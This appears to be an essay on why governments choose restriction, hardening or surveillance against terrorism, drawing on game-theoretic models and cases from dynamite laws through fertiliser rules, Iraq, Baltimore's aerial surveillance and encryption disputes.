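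## How governments choose between restricting, defending and watching

Governments sometimes choose surveillance that protects people poorly, as the United States did with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Game theory offers several possible reasons. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, what each can do and what each wants. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

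### Attackers who switch methods

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to test how different kinds of transnational terrorism (terrorism involving more than one country) changed after this and five other policies began. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but that assassinations, kidnappings and hostage sieges increased.

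In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses, saying that they switch to a similar type of attack when one type requires more resources. Suppose a group has 12 units of money and labour, and values a hijacking and a kidnapping equally. If a hijacking takes 3 units and a kidnapping takes 4, the group carries out four hijackings. If the government installs detectors and a hijacking then takes 6 units, the group carries out three kidnappings instead. The detectors stop all four hijackings but reduce the total number of attacks by only one.

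They could even increase deaths. If the average kidnapping killed two people and the average hijacking one, deaths would rise from four to six. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that kidnappings did cause more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. They describe a similar switch after the United States fortified its embassies, when attacks on embassy grounds fell but attacks on diplomats elsewhere rose.

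Attackers also found ways around the detectors. Between 1978 and 1981 some hijackers smuggled plastic guns on board, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

The detectors may not be the only reason hijackings fell, because the United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijackers in February 1973. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that evaluates crime prevention methods, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. The evidence for most other measures is weaker. A review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism, and some signs that certain measures increase terrorism.

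If governments restrict one method of attack, plotters can switch to another. This gives governments a sound reason to value intelligence, which can stop plotters whatever method they choose. The argument supports informants and targeted surveillance as much as mass surveillance, and plotters can also stop using a phone they think someone is monitoring. Switching may matter less for a lone attacker who knows how to use only one weapon.

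### When defence catches up

Whether defending targets is a good alternative to surveillance also depends on how much each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker wants to find flaws that the defender has missed, and the defender wants to find them first. If the software has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random until none are left, then:

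Flaws only the attacker knows = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Defenders benefit later, because they eventually find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find the same pattern in a model of armies. While forces are small, an invader can concentrate at a weak point in the line, but no weak point remains once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

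They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must hold against attack, and the defender must be able to defend every point fully. Lower investment must leave gaps the attacker can use. The attacker must succeed overall if it gets through at any point, and fail if every point holds.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover every point. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, then on average one missile in an attack of 10 gets through, and ten in an attack of 100. Doubling both missiles and interceptors therefore doubles the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms might eventually meet the condition, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers. They leave terrorism and attacks with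 pathogens to future work.

In their software model, a repaired flaw protects against any number of attackers, so if the defender has found all 10 flaws, a million new hackers gain nothing. With interception, each new attacker increases the share of plots that the authorities must stop. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, and it treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, although users still have to install the repair. The example also assumes that both sides invest equally. If a new tool helps attackers first, or if defenders can't afford to use it, defenders may never reach the point where extra investment favours them.

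### An agency that gains from weaker privacy

In the models so far, the government wants only to reduce attacks. *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (Dragu, 2011) models a terrorist organisation and an antiterrorist agency that also wants to limit its own effort. The law sets the level of privacy, then the agency chooses how hard to work and the terrorists choose how active to be. Weaker privacy makes the agency's work easier and the terrorists' activity harder.

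Dragu finds that weaker privacy does not necessarily reduce the risk of an attack, but that the agency always prefers it. An invented example shows how both can be true:

Chance of a successful attack = a × (1 − e)

Here a is the chance that the group launches an attack, and e is the chance that the agency stops it. The agency loses 100 if an attack succeeds, and loses ce²/2 in effort either way. The group gains 30 if an attack succeeds, and loses ka²/2 in preparation either way. Each does best, given what the other does, when e = 100a/c and a = 30(1 − e)/k. Now suppose that weaker privacy cuts c from 25 to 20 and raises k from 30 to 100.

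| | Strong privacy | Weak privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group launches an attack | 20% | 12% |
| Chance that the agency stops it | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of a successful attack | 4% | 4.8% |
| Agency's expected loss from attacks | 4 | 4.8 |
| Cost of the agency's effort | 8 | 3.6 |
| Agency's total loss | 12 | 8.4 |

When privacy is weak, the group attacks less often, so the agency cuts its effort, by enough that a successful attack becomes more likely. This leaves the public with less security as well as less privacy, but the agency is still better off because the effort it saves outweighs the added risk.

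This outcome is far from certain. It depends here on weaker privacy hindering the terrorists much more than it helps the agency. If only the agency's costs fell, it would work harder and the risk would drop. The risk would also drop if the agency kept up its effort after privacy weakened. The more general finding is that the agency wants weaker privacy whether the risk rises or falls, so its request is not good evidence that the change would make anyone safer. That is a problem for legislators, who rely on the agency's expertise.

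Fear of blame can strengthen this preference. Officials who shut down a surveillance programme may be blamed for the next attack, even if the programme would not have stopped it. They are much less likely to lose their jobs over a slight loss of privacy for millions of people.

### Voters who reward what they can see

Elections make politicians answer for the results of counterterrorism, but they can also distort how governments spend on it. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, shows this with a model of voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government divides its money between measures that voters can see, each of which works against one kind of attack, and general measures that they cannot see, such as intelligence. The terrorists then choose how to attack. Because the government's priorities differ from the voters', voters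 cannot trust it to spend well on what they can't observe.

Suppose a government has 10 units to spend on airport screening and intelligence work. Each of the first 4 units spent on screening prevents 3 units of harm, and each further unit prevents 1. Each unit spent on intelligence prevents 2. The government prevents the most harm, 24 units, by spending 4 units on screening and 6 on intelligence.

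Voters cannot check the intelligence budget, so demanding more intelligence spending would be useless. They can demand more screening, and it makes sense to demand more than 4 units because the extra screening does some good. If staying in office is worth 8 units to the government, it will spend up to 8 on screening to satisfy them and keep the other 2 for itself. This prevents only 16 units of harm, even though nobody has misunderstood anything. The example is extreme because most governments also have their own reasons to prevent attacks, but those governments are still biased toward screening.

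Terrorists make the problem worse when they switch methods. If they respond to airport screening by attacking trains, voters see that trains need protection and demand that too, while general measures that work against both kinds of attack remain underfunded.

This model predicts more street cameras, identity checks and well-publicised laws, but it does not explain secret programmes such as the NSA's. Dragu's model fits those better, especially since falling costs let an agency watch more people without asking for much more money.

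### How a legal limit can improve security

Public demand for security can also push a government into measures that make people less willing to help it. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) models an elected executive, a representative voter and a community whose members could help prevent attacks, for example by reporting suspicious behaviour. The executive chooses how repressive its counterterrorism will be, and the community chooses how much to help. The community dislikes attacks but cares less about preventing them when it expects harsher treatment. The voter then sees whether an attack occurred and decides whether to keep the executive in office.

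The executive keeps adding measures until:

Reduction in risk from a little more repression × (Δ + QR) = its extra cost

Δ is how much the executive cares about avoiding an attack for its own sake, R is the value of holding office, and Q is how much an attack lowers the chance of re-election. Dragu and Polborn cite a study of more than 800 elections in 115 countries, which found that attacks with at least one casualty made a change of government 20.3 percent more likely, compared with 1.3 percent for attacks with no deaths or injuries.

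Much counterterrorism is secret, so people decide how much to help based on the measures they expect. The executive cannot win more help by quietly using fewer measures, so it leaves the community's help out of account when choosing them. Suppose the risk of an attack is 40 percent if nobody does anything. Light measures cut it by 10 percentage points and heavy measures by 14. The community's help cuts it by another 15 points if people expect light measures, but by only 8 if they expect heavy ones.

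| | Community expects light measures | Community expects heavy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Executive uses light measures | 15% | 22% |
| Executive uses heavy measures | 11% | 18% |

Heavy measures reduce the risk of an attack by 4 percentage points, whatever people expect the executive to do. Suppose the executive also counts their drawbacks as 6 units greater than those of light measures. If the executive values each point at 1 unit, the reduction is worth only 4 units, so the executive will use light measures. People will expect that, and the risk will be 15 percent. Now suppose an election is approaching and voters care more about security, which raises the value of each point to 2 units. The reduction is then worth 8 units, so the executive will use heavy measures. People will foresee this and help less, and the risk will rise to 18 percent.

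A law that bans the heavy measures brings the risk back down to 15 percent. It also cuts the executive's total loss from 42 units (18 × 2 + 6) to 30. A promise of restraint would work less well, because people cannot check it until long afterwards and a politician facing an election has a strong reason to break it. After a major attack, lawmakers can still loosen the ban, as long as they consider how the community is likely to react.

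The model depends on how much a community's help matters and how strongly repression discourages it. Dragu and Polborn cite research on Muslim communities in the United States and Britain, which found that people's willingness to help depended mainly on whether they saw counterterrorism as legitimate. There is also some evidence that harsher measures provoke a backlash. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for about three months after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, and returned to their earlier average within about a year. But an air raid is very different from surveillance, and people may react less strongly to monitoring that covers everyone than to police who single out their community.

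Many lone attackers tell a friend or relative about their plans, even if they belong to no community that knows of them. Those friends and relatives have to decide whether to call the police, so the model may apply to them too. The model also requires the public to know the law and believe that the government obeys it. A secret legal interpretation, like the one that allowed bulk collection under Section 215, would undermine that belief once it became public.

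### What the models lead us to expect

A simple comparison of costs suggests when a government should prefer each response. Controlling a chokepoint requires supervising every supplier, hardening targets requires protecting every target, because attackers will switch to any that are missed, and mass surveillance requires watching everyone. If supervising a supplier costs $1 million a year, 200 suppliers cost $200 million. If protecting a target costs the same, 50 power stations cost $50 million, but 50,000 crowded places cost $50 billion. Watching every American would cost about $46 billion at Bostrom's hypothetical price, slightly less than protecting the crowded places but over 200 times as much as supervising the suppliers.

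These prices are invented, and the comparison favors surveillance because it assumes that all the responses work equally well. It still leads to three expectations that can be checked against past cases.

| Conditions | Expected main response | What would count against the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need an input that is scarce and traceable | Chokepoint control | The government leaves the input uncontrolled and watches the public instead |
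| Attackers have few worthwhile targets | Hardening | The government leaves those targets exposed and relies on restricting the technology or watching the public |
| Neither condition holds, and information is cheap to collect | Mass surveillance | The government relies for years on punishment or targeted surveillance, or simply accepts the danger |

If attackers need a scarce input and have few targets, a government may well both control access to the input and harden the targets. If attackers don't need a scarce input and have many targets, but information is hard to obtain, the government should rely mainly on punishment and targeted surveillance.

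A researcher has to judge whether an input is scarce and traceable before looking at how the government responded. Otherwise, the researcher could easily explain away any surveillance programme by deciding afterwards that the input was not scarce. An input is scarce if it has few suppliers and attackers have no good substitute, and traceable if a supplier can record who receives it. Records of who buys a chemical should count as chokepoint control, unless officials use them to search for suspects among the general public.

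If Dragu's political model is right, security agencies will ask for more access to information whether or not a chokepoint exists, so their requests are weak evidence that a spreading technology caused the surveillance. A more informative test is to compare what legislatures grant with and without a chokepoint. If surveillance grows equally in both cases, the spread of capability is probably not the main reason. If Bueno de Mesquita's model is right, governments will favour visible measures after a frightening attack even when hidden ones would work better. A government that responded to public fear mainly by expanding secret programmes would be evidence against that model.

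A surveillance system that a government built before a technology spread cannot be a response to that spread, although it could be preparation for it. The best evidence that losing a chokepoint leads to mass surveillance would be a government that controlled an ingredient, then began to watch the public after attackers found a substitute it could not control. The country and its institutions would be largely the same before and after, so the loss of the chokepoint would be a more convincing explanation for the change.

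## Home-made bombs, from dynamite to improvised explosive devices

Governments have been dealing with bombs made by small groups for about 150 years, long enough to check the three expectations in very different conditions. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Between 1881 and 1885, Irish republicans known as Fenians, many of them based in the United States, bombed targets in Britain, including the Tower of London and the House of Commons.

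### Dynamite

Britain already controlled explosives under the Explosives Act 1875, which Parliament had passed mainly to prevent accidents. The Act covered their manufacture, storage, sale, transport and import. A person could still keep up to 30 pounds of gunpowder for private use, with separate limits for other explosives, according to an April 1883 notice in The London Gazette.

In March 1883 a bomb damaged government offices in Whitehall, and a few weeks later the police found a secret explosives workshop in Birmingham. On 9 April both houses of the UK Parliament passed the *Explosive Substances Act 1883* in a single day. The act allowed a life sentence for causing a dangerous explosion, and up to 14 years for anyone who had explosives in suspicious circumstances and could not show a lawful purpose. It counted ingredients as explosives, so someone could go to prison for failing to explain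 an otherwise ordinary purchase.

The Attorney General could order an inquiry before the police had charged anyone. Witnesses had to answer even if they incriminated themselves, but prosecutors could use the answers against them only in a perjury case. As a safeguard, prosecutors needed the Attorney General's consent to take any case beyond its first steps. The act made suspects easier to question and punish, but it created no record of who bought explosives.

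That same spring the Metropolitan Police formed a Special Irish Branch to find the bombers. The Irish campaign ended in 1885, but the detectives moved on to anarchists and other radicals. The unit, later known as Special Branch, lasted until 2006.

French laws focused more on opinions. On 9 December 1893 the anarchist Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies, injuring many people but killing nobody. Within ten days parliament passed laws against praising such attacks, joining a group that planned crimes, and possessing explosives without good reason. In July 1894, after an anarchist murdered President Sadi Carnot, another law banned anarchist propaganda and took such cases away from juries. That August the government tried 30 people, including anarchist writers and burglars, as members of a single conspiracy. The jury rejected the conspiracy charge and convicted only three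 of the burglars, for theft.

After an anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, delegates from 21 countries met in Rome to discuss a joint response. Most agreed to set up national offices that would watch anarchists and exchange information about them, using a standard method of describing a suspect's appearance. Britain did not sign the agreement.

| Measure | Control of explosives | Action against people |
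|---|---|---|
| Explosives Act 1875 | Rules for making, storing and selling | Little |
| Explosive Substances Act 1883 | Search and forfeiture | Long sentences, compulsory questioning |
| Special Branch, from 1883 | None | Informers and surveillance of suspects |
| French laws of 1893–94 | Stricter rules on possession | Bans on propaganda and on criminal groups |
| Rome conference, 1898 | A call for laws against unlawful possession | Shared police files on anarchists |

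Dynamite came from factories, and Cronin's finding that most bombings happened within 150 miles of one suggests that supply mattered. Britain could therefore restrict the supply, and did, but it also built a political police force. Governments also took new measures against anarchists in response to two murders that didn't involve dynamite, Carnot's with a knife and Elisabeth's with a sharpened file. The police were watching a movement, whatever weapons its members chose. They had only paper files and informers and could hardly have watched the whole public, so governments' reliance on punishment and targeted surveillance is what the cost comparison would predict.

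### The American fertiliser rule

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. The bomb's main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. The federal explosives agency and the fertiliser industry responded with a voluntary scheme for reporting thefts and suspicious activity, according to MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011). Researchers also looked for a way to make the fertiliser useless in bombs, but the industry's spokeswoman said this had proved impossible.

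Twelve years passed before Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate ammonium nitrate sales. The December 2007 law required a final rule within a year, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Long Awaited Ammonium Nitrate Security Regulations Announced*. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) was still only a proposal. It would have required buyers and sellers to register with the department, keep records, and report any theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it, according to Newsday's *U.S. to propose ammonium nitrate regulations*.

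The fertiliser industry wanted the rule. According to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015), mining companies, which use the chemical for blasting, wanted an exemption because another agency already regulated them. A DHS official said the department was trying to balance safety against economic effects. In September 2025, almost 17 years after the deadline, DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed a revised proposal as the next step, with the date still "To Be Determined".

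### The lapse of the chemical-facility programme

The United States did regulate places that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security designated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each had to meet 18 security standards, allow inspections, and have employees with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

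The programme was due to expire unless Congress renewed it. The House voted 409 to 1 for renewal in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate and the programme lapsed, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). It has not come back. In January 2025 the government withdrew a planned revision of the rules, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025). The administration then proposed cutting 178 posts and $40 million in its budget for 2026, citing the lapse and the delay to the fertiliser rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026).

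*Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the consequences. The number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. Facility owners now decide for themselves what security they need, and they have lost the watchlist checks, which they cannot do themselves because only the government holds the list.

Those checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. They cost about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That is cheap if one of the 13 would have attacked a chemical plant, but being on a watchlist is very different from planning an attack, and the checks could find only people the government already suspected. GAO recommended that DHS look for a way to offer the checks voluntarily. DHS refused, and GAO accepted that a voluntary scheme would raise difficult legal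 and practical questions.

Nobody has measured how much the lapse reduced safety, and DHS no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. But the lapse shows that a government can let a chokepoint control expire even when almost every legislator who voted on it wanted to keep it.

### Attackers who change ingredients

A finished fertiliser rule might not have achieved much alone. The National Academies report *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), by a committee that advised the US government, concluded that controlling one chemical cannot adequately reduce the threat. The committee identified 28 chemicals that people could use to make explosives, most of them easy to buy. It also found that most bombings in the United States used commercial products such as gunpowder, which controls on ingredients would not affect. Terrorists can also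 switch from bombs to knives, guns or vehicles.

Northern Ireland was the committee's main example of substitution. The authorities restricted individual chemicals from the 1970s, but the Provisional IRA switched to others and kept causing as much damage. This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which a government loses a chokepoint and then starts to watch the public. The British army built up files on a large part of the population, but it was already collecting names at checkpoints and on doorsteps in the early 1970s, when the chemical controls were new. The failure of those controls therefore cannot explain why the surveillance began.

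The committee compared four ways to control sales to the public:

| Option | What a buyer faces | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No sale above a set amount or strength | Hobbyists and small users lose access |
| Licence | A background check and proof of need | Officials have to process every applicant |
| Registry | Identification and a signature | The state gains records on many innocent buyers |
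| Voluntary measures | Trained shop staff who report suspicious behaviour | Sellers may not take part |

None of the options was clearly best. Stricter controls would do more to keep chemicals from attackers, but they would also disrupt more legitimate trade and push more attackers towards substitutes. The committee recommended covering several chemicals at once and paying particular attention to online sales, where sellers don't meet buyers in person. It also wanted policymakers to weigh the options before a crisis, because people under pressure after an attack tend to favour any action over none.

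The National Academies noted that the United States had no large bomb attack between 1995 and its committee's study, although smaller bombs exploded in Boston, New York and New Jersey. The lack of large attacks is weak evidence that controls are unnecessary, because voluntary reporting and police informants may have stopped some plots, and large bomb attacks were rare before 1995 too.

### Licences and reports in Europe

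The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts chemicals that can be used to make explosives. It replaced weaker rules from 2013 and has applied since February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*. Members of the public may not buy or own the most dangerous of these chemicals above set concentrations, though countries may issue licences that allow it. Officials deciding on a licence must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether something safer would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the Union, according to the European Parliament.

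The 2013 rules had also let countries allow sales to anyone who showed identification and signed a register. The 2019 regulation ended that option for the restricted chemicals, which tightened control of them but reduced one kind of record about ordinary buyers. Businesses and farmers can still buy without a licence, but sellers must check and record who they are.

Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions. They do the monitoring themselves and send the police only the cases that worry them. This requires no central database of everyone's purchases, but it relies on sellers to notice when a purchase is suspicious.

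There is little evidence on how well the 2013 rules worked. The National Academies committee found early signs that they had reduced the supply of these chemicals and helped the police investigate, at some cost to industry and users. But according to the European Commission, terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. All of these attacks happened while the rules were in force, so determined groups could get around them, though this doesn't show how many plots the rules prevented.

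### The warning about Breivik

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then killed 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. To obtain fertiliser he had rented a farm and registered a farming business, so an order of several tonnes looked normal. A licensing system that exempts farmers would probably have allowed the order.

In late 2010 Breivik paid a Polish company a small sum for chemicals. Norwegian customs officers, who were taking part in an international project to track such purchases, put his name on a list of a few dozen customers and sent it to the Police Security Service. The service did not act on the list for months and never investigated Breivik. A government commission concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of him before the attack if it had worked better, but did not find that the service could and should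 have prevented the attack.

This shows the advantage of monitoring a chokepoint over watching everyone. If the list had 50 names, one in 50 was a future attacker, a rate 20,000 times as high as Bostrom's one in a million. A few officers could have checked all the names in a week or two, and anyone who compared the list with fertiliser orders would have had good reason to visit Breivik's farm. This list is famous only because Breivik was on it, and security services receive many others that contain no attackers. Still, Norway already had enough information to start asking questions, and collecting more data about other Norwegians would have added to the backlog.

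### Iraq and Afghanistan

In Iraq and Afghanistan, improvised explosive devices, which are bombs made outside a factory and often hidden beside roads, caused about half or more of American combat casualties. USA Today estimated that by 2013 the Pentagon had spent at least $75 billion countering them.

More than half of that money went on hardening. The Pentagon bought about 27,000 heavily armoured vehicles with hulls that deflect a blast from below. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found that these vehicles protected soldiers no better than medium-armoured ones that cost about a third as much. The Pentagon disputed this and credited the heavier vehicles with saving thousands of lives. The military also fitted vehicles with jammers to block the radio signals that set off many bombs, and bombers switched to triggers that did not need radio.

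Controlling the supply was harder. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but factories in Pakistan kept making it and smugglers brought it across the border. As pressure on that supply grew, bomb makers increasingly used a different chemical.

So the military also went after the people who paid for, built and planted the bombs, an approach it called attacking the network. Soldiers with handheld scanners recorded fingerprints, faces and irises at checkpoints, on patrols and in detention centres. By 2011 they had enrolled about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans, roughly a quarter of Iraqi men of fighting age and a sixth of Afghan ones. Laboratories lifted fingerprints from bomb fragments and compared them with these records. If a bomb maker had once been scanned at a checkpoint, soldiers could put a name to the print and raid the house.

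Aircraft also recorded people's movements. Angel Fire, a system American forces sent to Iraq in 2007, photographed a large part of a city about once a second. After an explosion, analysts could run the pictures backwards to see who had planted the bomb and which building they had come from.

Both methods largely avoid the base-rate problem because they start with a crime and look for the person responsible, rather than predicting who will commit one. But they prevent attacks only if the same people would strike again. Insurgent bomb makers built many bombs, so catching one of them could prevent later attacks. Against a lone attacker who strikes once, as Breivik did, the pictures would mostly be useful as evidence at trial.

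The records also outlasted the government the Americans had built. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they reportedly captured some of the scanners, and Afghans who had worked with the Americans feared that their fingerprints would identify them.

### From Iraq to Baltimore

Ross McNutt, who led development of Angel Fire as an Air Force officer, later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company that offered similar filming to police forces. In 2016 Baltimore's police used the service for months without telling the public. They stopped after news reports caused an outcry, then started again openly in May 2020 with a six-month trial.

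The Fourth Circuit described the aerial surveillance in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Planes photographed about 32 square miles every second and covered about 90 percent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single dot. When someone committed a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts followed the dots to and from the scene, then tracked anyone those people had met. Analysts could fill gaps using street cameras and number-plate readers.

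A private foundation paid the $3.7 million bill for six months, or about $6 per resident. Bostrom's hypothetical price for surveillance was $140 per person a year. Baltimore's system recorded far less than a camera around everyone's neck would, but it shows that watching a whole city outdoors was already affordable.

Community activists sued before the flights began. They lost in the trial court in April 2020 and before three appeal judges in November. The flights had already stopped on 31 October because the trial period had ended. A new mayor who opposed the programme took office in December, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021 after what the court called mixed results. The police had deleted most of the pictures but kept about 14 percent, along with reports on 200 cases.

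The full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, ruled on 24 June 2021. The programme had already ended, and the ruling concerned the data the police had kept. The city had argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the judges disagreed, partly because no law prevented a later mayor from restarting the flights.

The city also argued that dots cannot identify anyone, and that the pictures stopped every night. The majority answered that most people start and end the day at home, so a dot that leaves the same house each morning can soon be linked to a name. It cited a study of phone locations in which four randomly chosen points singled out 95 percent of people. Detectives had always been allowed to follow a person for a short time, but recording everyone for weeks and then looking back was different because it revealed a person's habits and relationships.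 The court held that looking at the data was a search, and that doing it without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

The vote was 8 to 7. One dissenting judge called the ruling the most stunning judicial overreach in 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. The ruling may still allow a city to film everyone if it gets a warrant before looking at the footage.

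An audit found that the privacy rules failed while the planes were flying. The city had promised to keep unused pictures for only 45 days. It kept all of them for the first three months, and afterwards it kept a whole day's pictures whenever they were relevant to any case, as they were on most days.

### Where surveillance grew anyway

The first expectation doesn't apply to ammonium nitrate, which was never scarce in the relevant sense because attackers have good substitutes for it. The model would instead predict mass surveillance, since there are many possible targets and information is easy to collect. The United States did leave most fertiliser sales to voluntary reporting while the NSA collected nearly everyone's phone records. But that collection followed the hijackings of 2001, so it is poor evidence that bombs lead to surveillance.

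Europe is a better test of whether governments turn to mass surveillance only when they cannot control the material. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005, the EU adopted a law in 2006 that required phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications. It did not restrict the sale of bomb ingredients until seven years later. If surveillance were only a fallback, the EU would have restricted the chemicals first. This order better fits Dragu's model, in which security agencies want more information whether or not they have a good alternative. Chemical controls are also harder to apply, because they have to cover every shop that sells drain cleaner or fertiliser, while a few dozen phone companies already held most of the communications records.

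Iraq and Afghanistan fit the third expectation best. Bombers could choose from thousands of miles of road and had supplies coming across the border, and the Americans had plenty of money to collect information. Even there, most of the budget went to hardening, because the targets the Pentagon cared about most were its own vehicles, which it could count.

Occupation also removed many of the limits that apply at home. An Afghan who objected to an iris scan at a checkpoint could not vote against the American officials who had ordered it, and had little chance of challenging it in an American court. Baltimore's residents could both vote and sue, and voting got results sooner than the lawsuit, which the activists won almost eight months after the last flight.

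## Encrypted communications: when the state cannot listen

Encryption can hide what people planning an attack tell one another. The NSA discovered Najibullah Zazi in 2009 because it could read an email in which he asked an al-Qaeda courier about explosives. In May 2015, shortly before two gunmen attacked an exhibition in Garland, Texas, one of them exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist abroad. Seven months later, FBI director James Comey told the Senate that the bureau still could not read them.

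With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages, so the company that carries them cannot read them. Two phones can agree on a key using the same arithmetic that lets the police and a chemical supplier compare lists without revealing them. Starting from a public number g, one phone sends gᵃ and the other sends gᵇ, keeping a and b secret. Each phone raises the number it receives to its own secret power, and both get the same key because (gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ. The company sees gᵃ and gᵇ but has no practical way to work out the key. It may still know who contacted whom and when, which is often enough to start an investigation.

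Strong encryption spread much like other capabilities that states once kept largely to themselves. The United States listed strong encryption software as a munition until 1996. In 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption by default for more than a billion people.

### What governments have asked for

| Demand | How it works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | A trusted body keeps a copy of every key and releases it to police who have legal authority | A thief who copies the store can read everything, and criminals can use software without escrow |
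| Compelled decryption | The law requires a suspect to unlock a device or hand over a key | Police must already have a suspect, who may prefer the penalty for refusing |
| Exceptional access | A company keeps a way into its own product and uses it when it receives a warrant | An intruder who finds the way in can use it too |
| Scanning on the device | A phone checks messages or pictures before encrypting them and reports matches | Offenders can switch apps or alter files, and whoever controls the list decides what every phone looks for |

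Only scanning messages on the device is mass surveillance in itself. Escrow and exceptional access keep everyone's messages readable to the state, though officials may read very few of them. Compelled decryption affects only suspects. In Britain, a suspect who refuses faces up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. That is a weak deterrent for someone hiding evidence of murder. Many apps also delete old keys, so a suspect may have nothing useful to hand over.

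If spreading capability forces states to watch everyone, they should eventually outlaw encryption they can't read. The cost comparison instead suggests that governments will rely mainly on punishment and targeted surveillance. Encryption software is free to copy, so it isn't a scarce input, but it makes messages hard to read in bulk. The test is imperfect because a government can also pass a law that makes the messages easy to read again.

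### The United States from 1993 to 2016

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. Under its key escrow system, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police who obtained both halves could use a block of data sent with each call to recover the key to that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the block had a valid 16-bit checksum.

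In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user of the Clipper chip could try random blocks until one passed the chip's check. About one in 65,536 does, and finding one took roughly 42 minutes on average. The callers would then have strong encryption that the government could not open, which defeated the purpose of the scheme, though the flaw did not let strangers listen. Privacy groups and the computer industry opposed the chip, foreign customers had no reason to buy it, and the administration had given up on it by 1996.

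The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of October 1994 required phone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order could tap a line. But a company did not have to decrypt a customer's call unless it had supplied the encryption and could unlock it.

Two days after the September 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. The Patriot Act expanded surveillance in many ways but did not restrict encryption.

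The next major dispute began after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone, which might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and the delays between guesses. Without them, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, at 80 milliseconds a guess. Apple refused, arguing that the software could open other phones and that other governments would demand it too.

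In March, the day before the hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party might have another way to unlock the phone. The FBI then unlocked it, reportedly found nothing important, and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that one FBI unit had asked its contractors for help only shortly before the government went to court, and that one of them was already close to a solution. This fits Dragu's model, in which agencies always prefer easier access.

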